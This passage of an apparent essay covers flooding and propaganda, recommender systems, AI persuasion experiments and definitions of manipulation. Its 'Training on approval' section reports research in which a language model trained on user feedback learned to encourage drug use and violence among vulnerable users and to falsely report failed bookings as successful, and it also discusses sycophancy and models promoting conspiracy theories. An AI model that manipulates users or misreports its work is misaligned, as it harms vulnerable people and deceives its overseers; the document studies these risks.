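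A reader who knew which of the nine reports to trust could ignore the other eight and stay at 90%. But if it takes five minutes to check whether a report is reliable, the reader will need about 25 minutes on average to find the good one. Someone who would spend at most 20 minutes on the question should give up at the start, although they would have checked a single report.

### Flooding as a form of censorship

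The political scientist Margaret Roberts made "flooding" a term for a kind of censorship. In her doctoral dissertation on China, *Fear, Friction, and Flooding* (Roberts, 2014), she first used the word in a different sense, to mean getting many sources to repeat the same perspective. For instance, officials who wanted a controversial chemical plant built gave newspapers studies that played down the environmental damage, and hired experts to post in online forums.

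Roberts contrasts flooding with friction, which makes unwanted information slower or harder to reach. Both rely on people being unwilling to make much effort. When China began slowing Google's services in 2010, most of the young Gmail users she interviewed switched to Chinese providers, and many did not know the government was responsible. Google's share of the Chinese search market fell from almost a quarter in 2010 to 3% in 2013, though some observers thought it was already losing to a local competitor.

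To test whether flooding spreads a message, Roberts collected 82,972 articles that 17 provincial newspapers published in 2012. The more newspapers had coordinated on an article, the more likely its phrases were to appear elsewhere online, including on foreign blogs. This is a correlation, and important events would probably get more coverage in both newspapers and blogs even without coordination.

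*How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) found that the government's fake posts avoided controversial subjects and mostly praised China, its revolutionary history or other symbols of the regime. Many people had assumed that the writers were paid to argue with the government's critics. The researchers estimated that the government fabricates about 448 million posts a year. They extrapolated that figure from nearly 44,000 posts found in leaked emails from a single county, according to Harvard Magazine's *Fake social media posts aim to distract*.

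These posts bury the subject without contradicting one another. Roberts had widened her definition by the time of her 2018 book *Censored*. A summary by New Books Network describes flooding as publishing information to "distract, confuse, or dilute". Only confusion requires conflicting accounts, but confusion and distraction both work because readers have limited time.

In the interview *Molly Roberts on Censored* (Chen, 2020), Roberts says that this kind of censorship tends to fail in a crisis, when people search harder because their safety is at stake. Conflicting accounts might work better than distraction then, since people who search harder also find more of them. Roberts adds that she can't say much about whether censorship changes opinions, because her research measured what information people reached.

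### The "firehose of falsehood"

Conflicting accounts are central to *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Paul and Matthews's 2016 report for RAND, an American research organisation. The report describes Russian propaganda as high in volume, fast, repetitive, and committed to neither truth nor consistency. Its main example of inconsistency is the Russian accounts of the shooting down of Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014.

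According to RAND's *Russian Propaganda Is Pervasive, and America Is Behind the Power Curve* (2016), various Russian sources claimed that a Ukrainian fighter jet had shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, that Ukrainian ground forces had been aiming at President Putin's plane, and that Ukrainian air traffic controllers had forced the airliner over a war zone. Dutch investigators found that a Russian-made Buk missile had brought it down.

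The three stories contradict each other about what happened, but they all blame Ukraine. A reader who treats them as rival explanations and gives each a 15% chance of being true would reject each story but still think there is a 45% chance that Ukraine was to blame. So inconsistent propaganda can persuade as well as confuse. According to RAND's commentary, the aim of inconsistent claims is to see which ones various audiences accept, much as a company might test different advertisements.

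Christopher Paul, one of the report's two writers, also argues in RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) that if most sources deserve distrust, people will probably discount the few good ones too. Paul and Matthews cite research suggesting that people favour experts when there is little information, and other users when there is a lot. If that is right, a flood of accounts could make people stop listening to experts even if none of the accounts attacked them.

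The report reviews earlier psychology research and does not test how Russian propaganda affects people. According to some of the research it cites, inconsistency can make messages less persuasive when people scrutinise what a single source has told them. Paul and Matthews think that using many sources offsets this, but their review can't establish whether it does in practice.

### Getting a flood through a recommender

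People who want to flood a platform have to get its ranking system to recommend their content. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) simulated how coordinated accounts might do this. Its main experiments had 200 simulated users and 1,000 items. The coordinated accounts promoted 40 of the items by interacting with them repeatedly. *CoSimRec* then measured how many more of the other users' recommendations were for those 40 items than in an otherwise identical run without the campaign.

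| Data used to build the simulation | Random ranking | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by several kinds of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 points | 2.6 points | 8.4 points |
| Films | 0.0 points | 14.1 points | 15.6 points |
| Music | 0.0 points | 47.0 points | 39.4 points |

The campaign gained nothing under a random ranking, which does not depend on what the accounts do. When the ranking responded to activity, the campaign took up to 47% of other users' recommendations. For news, the case closest to flooding, the campaign gained less than one place in a list of ten. The gains on music also shrank when Li and colleagues added more users without enlarging the campaign.

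The simulation measures exposure and does not model belief. The result does not depend on whether the 40 items agree, so a campaign could presumably promote 40 conflicting stories in the same way. In either case, the flood comes from outside the recommender, which amplifies it because the fake activity looks like interest.

Pescetelli and colleagues (2022) modelled belief in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*. They simulated 100 users whose opinions ran from 0 to 1, with 0.5 meaning undecided, and added one bot that always expressed an opinion of 0.8. A simple recommender learned from everyone's engagement which opinions to show each user. On average, only about two users engaged with the bot at each step, but users' opinions ended up 11 to 15 percentage points from where they ended in runs without the bot, mostly in the bot's direction.

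Pescetelli and colleagues attribute much of this to the bot's effect on what the recommender learned. However, they used the recommender both with and without the bot, so the comparison doesn't separate the recommender's contribution from that of users passing the bot's opinion to each other.

In some longer runs the bot had an effect closer to flooding. The users were moving towards 0, but the bot kept pulling them back, so they stayed undecided for longer. Pescetelli and colleagues had assumed that people engage more with confident opinions, so engagement fell. If real people do, training a recommender on engagement would discourage it from confusing them.

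### What conflicting information does to people

Experiments show that contradiction can cancel out accurate information. In *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* (2017), Sander van der Linden and colleagues told some Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. These participants' estimates of scientific agreement rose by about 20 percentage points. Other participants read about a petition claiming that thousands of scientists disagreed, and their estimates fell by about 9 points. Among people who read both, the average estimate barely changed, as the nine-report example predicts for readers who can't tell which source to trust.

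Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke found a similar effect with vaccines in 2013. Students who read an article presenting arguments both for and against a link between vaccines and autism were less certain that there was no link than students who read only that scientists had found none. They were also more likely to think experts were divided.

Some evidence supports Paul's prediction about trust. In *Exposure to Higher Rates of False News Erodes Media Trust and Fuels Overconfidence* (2024), Sacha Altay and colleagues showed Americans sets of headlines that were between 17% and 83% false. People who saw more false headlines trusted the news less, but they were no worse at telling true headlines from false ones. The headlines were about different events, though, so the study tested exposure to false news rather than to conflicting accounts of one event.

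The distrust can also carry over to other subjects. Rebekah Nagler and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who had read conflicting health stories were later less receptive to health advice on unrelated topics where there is little disagreement. None of these experiments measured whether confused people read more or less afterwards, which is the outcome relevant to a recommender.

### Would a recommender do this unprompted?

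A short-sighted recommender might flood users with conflicting accounts because they can attract attention and replies. Novelty attracts attention, and there can be a new false account every hour while the true one stays the same. In *The Spread of True and False News Online* (2018), Soroush Vosoughi, Deb Roy and Sinan Aral examined about 126,000 stories on Twitter and found that the false ones were more novel and spread faster and further than the true ones. Each contradictory post also has readers who want to correct it, so these posts may attract replies, which X weights heavily.

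Unresolved questions might also bring people back. Someone who has seen four explanations for the factory explosion may check again tomorrow to find out which is right. Min Jeong Kang and colleagues reported in 2009 that people were most curious about the answers to trivia questions when they were moderately confident they knew them, and less curious when they were sure or had no idea. A few conflicting accounts may therefore hold people's interest better than a flood of them.

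People who feel overwhelmed may stop following the news. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey of 48 countries and territories, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news. Nearly a third of those people said the amount of news wore them out. More of them cited its effect on their mood, so the survey doesn't show how much avoidance comes from conflicting accounts.

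Flooding users with conflicting accounts can increase the time they spend on news in the short term but reduce it in the long term. Suppose users spend 10 minutes a day on a clear news feed and 12 on a confusing one, but each day 1% of the confusing feed's remaining readers give up on news. In a two-week A/B test, the confusing feed averages about 158 minutes per user and the clear feed 140. By day 39 the clear feed has the higher total, and after 90 days it averages 900 minutes per user, compared with 714 for the confusing feed.

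With these numbers, a recommender that planned further ahead would avoid flooding users with conflicting accounts, whereas a longer horizon made the sensational news feed more attractive to it. But people who give up on news may stay on the app and watch comedy instead. In that case, a platform could confuse its users about public affairs without losing much engagement.

No published study shows a recommender learning to flood its users with conflicting accounts. The research on China and Russia is about governments that chose their methods, and the simulations model outsiders who exploit the ranking.

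### The shooting of Charlie Kirk

Conflicting accounts can also accumulate without anyone planning it. The Media Manipulation Casebook explains that during breaking news, outlets and social media users sometimes publish unconfirmed details to keep the public informed, which leads to a period of confusion.

Conflicting accounts spread on X after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah on 10 September 2025. That evening the FBI's director, Kash Patel, announced on X that the suspect was in custody, then less than two hours later that the authorities had released the person. Users wrongly identified a retired banker in Toronto as the gunman. CBS News found ten posts by Grok, X's chatbot, that misidentified the suspect, and others that said reports about Kirk's condition conflicted when it was already certain that he had died. Two days after the shooting,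 officials announced the arrest of a 22-year-old man from Utah.

Patel soon corrected his mistaken first post, but a ranked feed can show the correction to fewer people than the mistake, or show the mistake after the correction. A score based on predicted likes and replies doesn't account for whether a later post has replaced an earlier one. The Kirk case shows that a recommender may have to choose among many conflicting accounts within hours. To find out whether X's ranking made the confusion worse, researchers would need to compare what users of the ranked and chronological feeds saw that evening, and what each group then believed.

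## When the recommender can write as well as choose

On the evening of the Kirk shooting, X's ranking could only choose among posts that already existed. A generative recommender can also write new items for a user or alter existing ones. It could have written a short account of what the police had confirmed or, equally, a new theory about the gunman.

*Generative Recommendation* (2023) proposes a design with an "AI editor", which adapts existing items to the user, and an "AI creator", which makes new ones. The results can go straight to the user or be ranked alongside human-made items. The term "generative recommender" can be confusing, because much of the research on generative recommenders concerns systems that use the same techniques to find existing items, which *Personalized Image Generation for Recommendations Beyond Catalogs* (2025) calls generative retrieval. That paper's system,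 REBECA, learns which pictures a user prefers and then makes new ones, without the user typing a request.

In the earlier example of a debate about closing a street to cars, suppose one reader is a retired baker. If none of the available articles mentions bakeries, a conventional recommender can only show her the nearest match. A generative recommender could write about a bakery whose sales doubled after its street closed. If the system learns only from clicks, her click on that story will train it to write similar ones, whether or not the bakery exists.

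*Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separates old problems that generation makes worse, such as bias, from new ones, such as recommending items that do not exist. A shopper will discover at the checkout that a product is imaginary, but the baker may never find out that the bakery was made up.

### What writing adds to selection

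A system that writes its own content comes closer to Kleinberg and colleagues' party host who could bioengineer the potato chips.

Suppose a model writes several drafts on a subject, and the chance that a particular reader clicks on a draft averages 5%, with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point and a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. If the system can tell which draft is best, it gets these click rates on average:

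| Drafts written | Click rate of the best draft |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% |
| 12 | 6.6% |
| 100 | 7.5% |
| 1,000 | 8.2% |

A conventional recommender gains in the same way from having many posts to choose from, but it may have thousands about a football final and none about bakeries on closed streets. A generative recommender can write a thousand drafts on either subject. Each additional draft adds less, and the gain depends on how much the drafts differ. With half the spread, the best of 1,000 drafts would get only 6.6%. The real gain would be smaller still, because some drafts would rank first only when the system overestimated their appeal.

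A recommender can also use a language model to analyze the posts it ranks. Older systems rely mainly on who responds to a post, so they have little information about a new one. A language model can identify which side a new post takes. It can also infer from a user's comments that she worries about deliveries, and write an answer to that worry before anyone has clicked on anything. Human creators adapt to a feed too, but they need time to notice what does well.

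### Systems in use in 2026

Large platforms already use language models to help choose what people see, as X does with its Grok-based ranking. But that model bases its rankings on each user's past activity, so the Grok name isn't evidence that it evaluates the arguments in a post.

Feeds of AI-made video have had mixed success. OpenAI launched the Sora app on 30 September 2025 and has not offered it since 26 April 2026, according to its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). Critics had warned about deepfakes and non-consensual images, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026), but Constantin's *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* (2026) attributes the closure to the computing power Sora used. Text costs far less to generate than video, so cost is less of a barrier to a feed of AI-written posts.

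Meta's equivalent, Vibes, also launched in September 2025, as a feed inside the Meta AI app. By February 2026, Meta was testing a separate Vibes app in Brazil and Mexico (Social Media Today, *Meta's Testing a Standalone AI Video App*). Meta said early interest was strong but gave no usage figures (Kumari, 2026, *Meta AI's Vibes video feed may soon get separate smartphone app*).

On both Sora and Vibes, users decided what to make and the recommender chose among the results, so neither feed was a generative recommender in the full sense. The feeds do show that people will watch AI-made content.

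Advertising comes closer. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Daniel Jiang and colleagues at Meta describe using records of how earlier advertisements had performed to train a language model to write ones that get more clicks. In a ten-week test with nearly 35,000 advertisers, click-through rates were 6.7% higher with this model than with one trained to imitate good advertisements. Advertisers still chose which of its suggestions to use.

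### How far written arguments move people

Experiments in which language models try to change people's minds give some idea of what a generative recommender could do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

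Talking to GPT-4o moved people 2.94 points further than reading a 200-word message it had written, an advantage of 41%. This implies that the message alone moved them about 7 points (2.94/0.41). The message's effect is more relevant to a feed, since most posts aren't conversations.

Information contributed most to the models' persuasiveness. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while telling it to appeal to people's moral values made it less persuasive than just asking it to persuade. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

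One of these methods closely resembles a recommender. Hackenburg and colleagues had a model write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and a second model picked the one it predicted would change the person's mind most. This added 2.3 points for open models that the researchers had trained only for ordinary conversation, but about 0.6 for commercial models. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more consistent replies, so picking the best one gains less, as in the example with half the spread.

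*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
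|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54, and answered almost instantly. When the researchers made the systems write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, they did no better than the coached debaters. The systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation under these limits and 37 without them. Their advantage therefore seems to come from supplying more material, not from a rhetorical skill that people lack.

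Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much the partner actually had. A recommender that learned from people's reactions would therefore learn little about avoiding falsehoods.

AI was also better than professional canvassers at raising money. People could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked to AI gave 21p more on average than a control group, while those who had talked to a canvasser gave 7p more.

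Most of the effects faded. Among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

### Arguing people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. A recommender that can only offer existing videos could not respond to each person's own evidence.

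This result raised the hope that truth has an advantage, so that if every side had an equally capable arguing machine, the side with the facts would win. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that the researchers had told to argue either for it or against it. Belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, changed as follows:

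| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Truth had no consistent advantage on average unless the researchers told the model to be accurate. A fifth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. So a developer can build a model that resists such instructions, but most of the models in this study did not resist them.

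Even accurate claims could mislead. In the quarter of conversations where GPT-4o argued for a theory most accurately, belief still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. The model could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context, similar to the feed with nine articles for the street closure and one against it. Checking each sentence a generative recommender writes for accuracy would not prevent this.

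Two other results favored the truth. People who talked to a second AI that corrected the false claims ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. When people wrote mock social media posts, arguments against a theory changed what they were willing to share much more than arguments for it did. A feed depends on what its users post, so this caution about sharing might limit how far an AI-written theory spreads, but it would offer less protection if the recommender wrote the posts itself.

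### Tailored arguments and chosen targets

Tailoring arguments to the listener made AI only slightly more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Giving models information about the person, such as their initial opinion and reasons for it, increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and none of the tailoring methods they tried added more than one point.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Francesco Salvi and colleagues, reports a more worrying result. In the study, 900 people debated either a human or GPT-4. GPT-4 was clearly more persuasive than the human debaters when it knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, but not clearly so without them. The estimates are imprecise, though, and a clear advantage in only one condition doesn't show that the facts made a large difference. The much larger experiments by Hackenburg and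 colleagues are the better guide to the size of the effect.

These experiments tested only one use of personal data. The researchers set the issue in advance, whereas a recommender can also choose which issue to raise with each person. It may have years of viewing records instead of a short questionnaire, and it can work out who is easiest to influence. Costello and colleagues estimated how much a person's belief in a conspiracy theory would differ depending on whether they heard the case for it or against it. The difference was 17.5 points for the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 for the most movable quarter. Choosing whom to target may therefore matter more than tailoring the message to each person.

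### Training on approval

In all these persuasion experiments, researchers told the model what to argue for. A recommender trained to raise engagement has no position to promote.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what a language model learns when its score depends on users' approval. They trained Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the model acted as a therapist and learned to encourage drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. In another, users asked it to book trips, and it learned to claim that a booking had succeeded when the booking system had failed.

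In a further test, only 2% of the therapist's users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and give everyone else ordinary advice. Training would find this policy because it earns more approval than treating everyone the same way. Suppose most users approve of sound advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time, while the vulnerable 2% approve of sound advice 40% of the time and of encouragement 90%. Sound advice for everyone would then earn approval 79.2% of the time, and encouraging only the vulnerable users would raise that to 80.2%.

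- Sound advice for everyone earns 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.40 = 79.2% approval.
- Encouragement for everyone earns 0.98 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 11.6%.
- Encouragement for the vulnerable and sound advice for the rest earns 0.98 × 0.80 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 80.2%.

Targeting gets the highest score, but a company that tracked only average approval would see it rise by one point. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not reveal the problem either. When Williams and colleagues removed from the training data conversations that another model had judged harmful, the booking assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of travelling.

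None of this required planning over many sessions. The training conversations lasted only one or two turns, and training became unstable when the researchers tried rewarding results over as many as ten turns. A system that optimizes only for short-term reward can learn to exploit vulnerable users if they approve immediately.

OpenAI has had a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably helped weaken the signal that kept flattery in check.

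### Training on attention

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a task much closer to a feed. Two small models, Qwen and Llama, wrote pairs of social media posts about news articles. Twenty simulated users picked the post they preferred in each pair, and El and Zou trained the models on the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict what the users would say about the posts.

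After this second version, Qwen's posts won 57.5% of comparisons with those of the untrained model. The share containing disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. One post about a bombing in Pakistan put the death toll at 80, when the article had said at least 78. The simulated users saw only the posts, so they couldn't penalise a model for departing from the article.

Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4% of comparisons, but its disinformation fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. So competing for attention doesn't always make a model less truthful, though both models became slightly more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour. El and Zou also tested one of their trained models on real people, who preferred its sales pitches to the untrained model's in 56% of comparisons. They did not test the social media posts on real people.

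### From a paid conversation to a feed

The people in the persuasion experiments were paying attention. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, participants were paid volunteers, and the typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Someone who spends five seconds on each post in a feed would scroll past 168 posts in that time and read perhaps 20 words of each. AI would then have little chance to use its main advantage, the amount of information it can supply. It might still persuade as well as a skilled human writer, at much lower cost.

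A feed can make up for some of this by repetition. In the 2025 experiments, roughly 40% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. If each monthly conversation added 10 points and 40% of the accumulated shift survived to the next, the total would level off at 10/(1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. Nobody has tested whether repeated conversations add up like this, or whether people tire of the arguments. By the same calculation, one post a month that moves its readers by a tenth of a point would have a negligible total effect, but a feed can show many such posts every day.

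Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that being persuasive doesn't guarantee an audience, and that messages usually differ far more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. This limits a campaign that has to get its messages in front of people, but it limits a platform's own recommender much less, because the recommender already decides what its users see.

The persuasion experiments used real people but told the models what to argue for. El and Zou and Williams and colleagues let the models learn what earned approval, but relied mainly on simulated people, who may be easier to fool than real ones or may reward different things. *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems* (2026) describes the risks of adding generative models to non-conversational recommenders as under-explored. Meta's advertising experiment did combine real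 users with a model trained to get clicks, and the model's advertisements got more clicks. Jiang and colleagues did not report whether those advertisements were less accurate or changed what people wanted.

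## Which of these influences are manipulation

Few people would call it manipulation when an advertisement for shoes makes someone want shoes. Any feed will have effects like this. Even a random feed has to put some post first, and people who see different posts will come to believe and want somewhat different things. If all influence counted as manipulation, every feed would be manipulative, so we need a standard for deciding which influences are illegitimate.

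People developed the usual standards for manipulation to judge each other. We call a salesman manipulative partly because of what he is trying to do, and it isn't obvious that a recommender is trying to do anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) reviews definitions from philosophy, law and AI research and finds that they draw on four concepts: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The paper doesn't combine these into its own definition, because each one has problems.

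### Incentive and intent

A system has an incentive to influence someone if doing so would raise its reward in training. Researchers can check for this incentive by drawing a diagram with arrows from the system's action to whatever it affects, and from there to the reward. If the system can raise its reward along a path through the user's preferences, it has an incentive to change them. A recommender that plans ahead has such a path, but a short-sighted one doesn't, because its diagram ends at the first click.

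This definition doesn't require the system to want anything. A system can have an incentive to change users without acting on it, since with too little data or training it may never learn that doing so increases its reward. Carroll and colleagues point out that manipulative behavior doesn't require an incentive either, because an untrained system with random settings could, by extraordinary luck, behave in the most manipulative way possible.

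Intent is meant to identify systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues say a system intends an effect if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. Hal Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier proposed a test based on criminal law. Under that test, a system intends a result if it could have acted otherwise, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. Another approach is to change the consequences of the system's actions and see whether it adapts. For example, if opera fans stopped staying longer on an app and chess fans started to, the test would be whether the recommender switched from promoting opera to promoting chess.

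Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. The recommender that Kasirzadeh and Evans trained estimated the clicks that would follow its polarising posts but didn't separately predict that users would become more partisan, so whether it "foresaw" the change depends on how loosely we use the word. Leaving intent out of the definition is also a problem, because a recommender that showed a harmful post once, at random, to find out how people responded would then count as manipulating them.

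### Covertness and harm

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their account, someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they accept it and coerced if they don't.

It is hard to decide which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert. Most users know that their feed is personalised, but hardly any know the weights. If ignorance of the weights is enough, nearly every recommendation is covert. Knowing about an influence also doesn't always make it harmless. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, give the example of a guilt trip, which can work on people who fully recognise it. A Snapchat user may understand why the app has streaks and still feel guilty about ending one.

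An action harms someone if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This test applies to software as well as to people, but it requires comparing what happened with something that didn't. The alternative to a recommender might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, and the user might have ended up with different politics in each case. Carroll and colleagues note that any choice of baseline, and any judgment about which changes are bad, will be politically contentious.

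Some manipulation may be beneficial. Many more people are registered as organ donors when they have to opt out than when they have to opt in, largely because changing a default takes effort. Someone can think an opt-out system is good policy and still feel that it takes advantage of people's inertia.

Some researchers avoid the problem by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, harmful or not. But under this definition, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises so that pupils learn faster would be manipulating them, even if they had asked for its help.

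### Hidden influence and bypassed reason

Daniel Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person makes them. This definition, which Carroll and colleagues quote, does not require harm.

Another view in philosophy is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning or exploits its flaws. For example, a recommender might steer users into a long video series that they finish because they have already spent hours on it, not because they enjoy it. The impulsive self that Kleinberg and colleagues describe, which moves to the next item without deliberating, is an obvious target for this kind of influence.

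Graphic warnings on cigarette packets are a problem for this view. They frighten or disgust smokers without giving them new information, but many people don't consider them manipulative. A defender of the view must also explain how someone can manipulate you with true statements. Carroll and colleagues imagine someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about recent crashes. You do reason about what you hear, but from an unrepresentative sample.

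Even so, the view adds something that the four criteria lack, because it considers how the influence works on the person.

### Three ways to influence a user

The short-sighted feed described earlier showed a reader nine articles in favour of closing a street to cars and one against. It left her almost certain that the closure would help the shops, although the evidence was evenly split. The recommender had no incentive to change her mind, because its score counted only the next click. She didn't know what the feed had left out. If she owns a shop and votes for a closure that ruins it, the feed has harmed her.

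The verdict on incentive could change if the company had kept this version of the recommender because it won a long A/B test, since that selection might have rewarded the change in her even though the score did not. For this sort of reason, Carroll and colleagues say that anyone looking for incentives should examine the whole training setup.

Suppose an app displays the number of friends who liked a post, but only when a model predicts that the number will bring the user back. Every number it displays is true, but the selection can mislead her, as the selection of comments on the film trailer did. By Ashton's test, the app intends to bring her back even though it is short-sighted, because it could have hidden the numbers, it predicts and records her return, and it benefits when she returns.

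The user sees the count but not the rule for displaying it. We can test whether the influence depends on hiding that rule by imagining a notice beside the count: "We show this number only when we expect it to bring you back." If the count would then no longer bring users back, the influence was covert in a way that matters, though the harm is usually a few wasted minutes.

Finally, suppose a planning recommender learns that opera fans stay on the app longer, and over several months gives someone who has never listened to opera a lasting love of it. She doesn't know why the clips kept appearing. The harm to her, if any, is hard to identify. But if quarrelsome people had stayed longer than opera fans, the same system would have given her a taste for quarrels, with the same incentive, intent and covertness. Anyone who thinks that only the quarrels would be manipulation has to distinguish the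 two cases by harm alone.

The method matters too. The system might have started with short, famous arias and moved on to whole acts, so that she could decide at each stage whether she liked what she heard. Or it might have played opera only when she was already in a good mood, so that she came to associate opera with feeling good. The second method bypasses her judgment in a way the first does not, though both serve the same aim.

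Brown argues that recommendations can help people discover who they are, and a new love of opera might be such a discovery. He also warns that people can draw false conclusions about themselves from a feed they don't understand. This user may take the clips as evidence that she was always an opera lover, but the system chose them because of how long opera fans stay.

| | One-sided feed | Friends' likes | Love of opera |
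|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to influence the user | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent | No | Yes | Yes |
| Covertness | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Harm | Possibly | Usually slight | None apparent |
| Bypasses or exploits weak reasoning | Yes, by accident | Probably | Depends on the method |

The choice of definition matters most for the one-sided feed and the love of opera. Under the definition Franklin and colleagues use, a system manipulates someone if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change them intentionally and covertly. This includes the love of opera, and the friends' likes if the hidden rule makes them covert enough, but not the one-sided feed. A definition based on covertness and harm would include the one-sided feed but not the love of opera.

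Words such as "intend" fit the opera case better than the feed, and it seems right to reserve "manipulation" for influence that a system would adjust to keep its effect. That doesn't excuse the one-sided feed. The recommender misled the shopkeeper by accident, but she is no better off for that, and a company that knows about the problem is responsible for fixing it.

### Approval after the change

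If the opera lover finds out how she acquired her taste and is glad of it, her approval might make the change legitimate. Relying on her approval is attractive because she, not the platform or a regulator, would decide what counts as an improvement. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking users beforehand what they want, such as how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking them after a change whether they approve.

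Later approval of a change can be weak evidence that the change was good for the person, because the change may have produced the approval. Someone who has become a fervent partisan will probably be glad of it, because she now thinks her former self was blind to the danger. Her approval is sincere, but she would have given it whether or not the change was good for her.

Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, explain why manipulation is a problem for some theories of autonomy. On one kind of theory, people act autonomously when they act on motives they recognise as their own. In Frankfurt's version, these are desires that we endorse on reflection. The philosopher Alfred Mele tests this kind of theory with a story about two colleagues. Ann works hard because she has come to value hard work over many years. Beth is more relaxed, until brainwashers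 secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Beth now endorses hard work as firmly as Ann does, but the values hardly seem to be her own.

On other theories, autonomy depends on whether people respond to good reasons, or on how they acquired their motives. These theories can distinguish Beth from Ann, but Bonicalzi and colleagues observe that it is hard to explain, without being arbitrary, which causes undermine autonomy and which are ordinary influences. Ann's parents and teachers also shaped her values without her consent.

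If we judged by the user's earlier preferences instead, hardly any education in music would count as a benefit. Before she had heard any opera, she would have preferred an evening of comedy.

A compromise is to give some weight to both selves, as the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019). Suppose that without the change, her evenings of comedy would be worth 6 to her now and 6 later. With the change, her evenings of opera are worth 2 by her earlier preferences and 9 by her later ones. If the later self has weight w, the change is an improvement when

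2(1 − w) + 9w > 6

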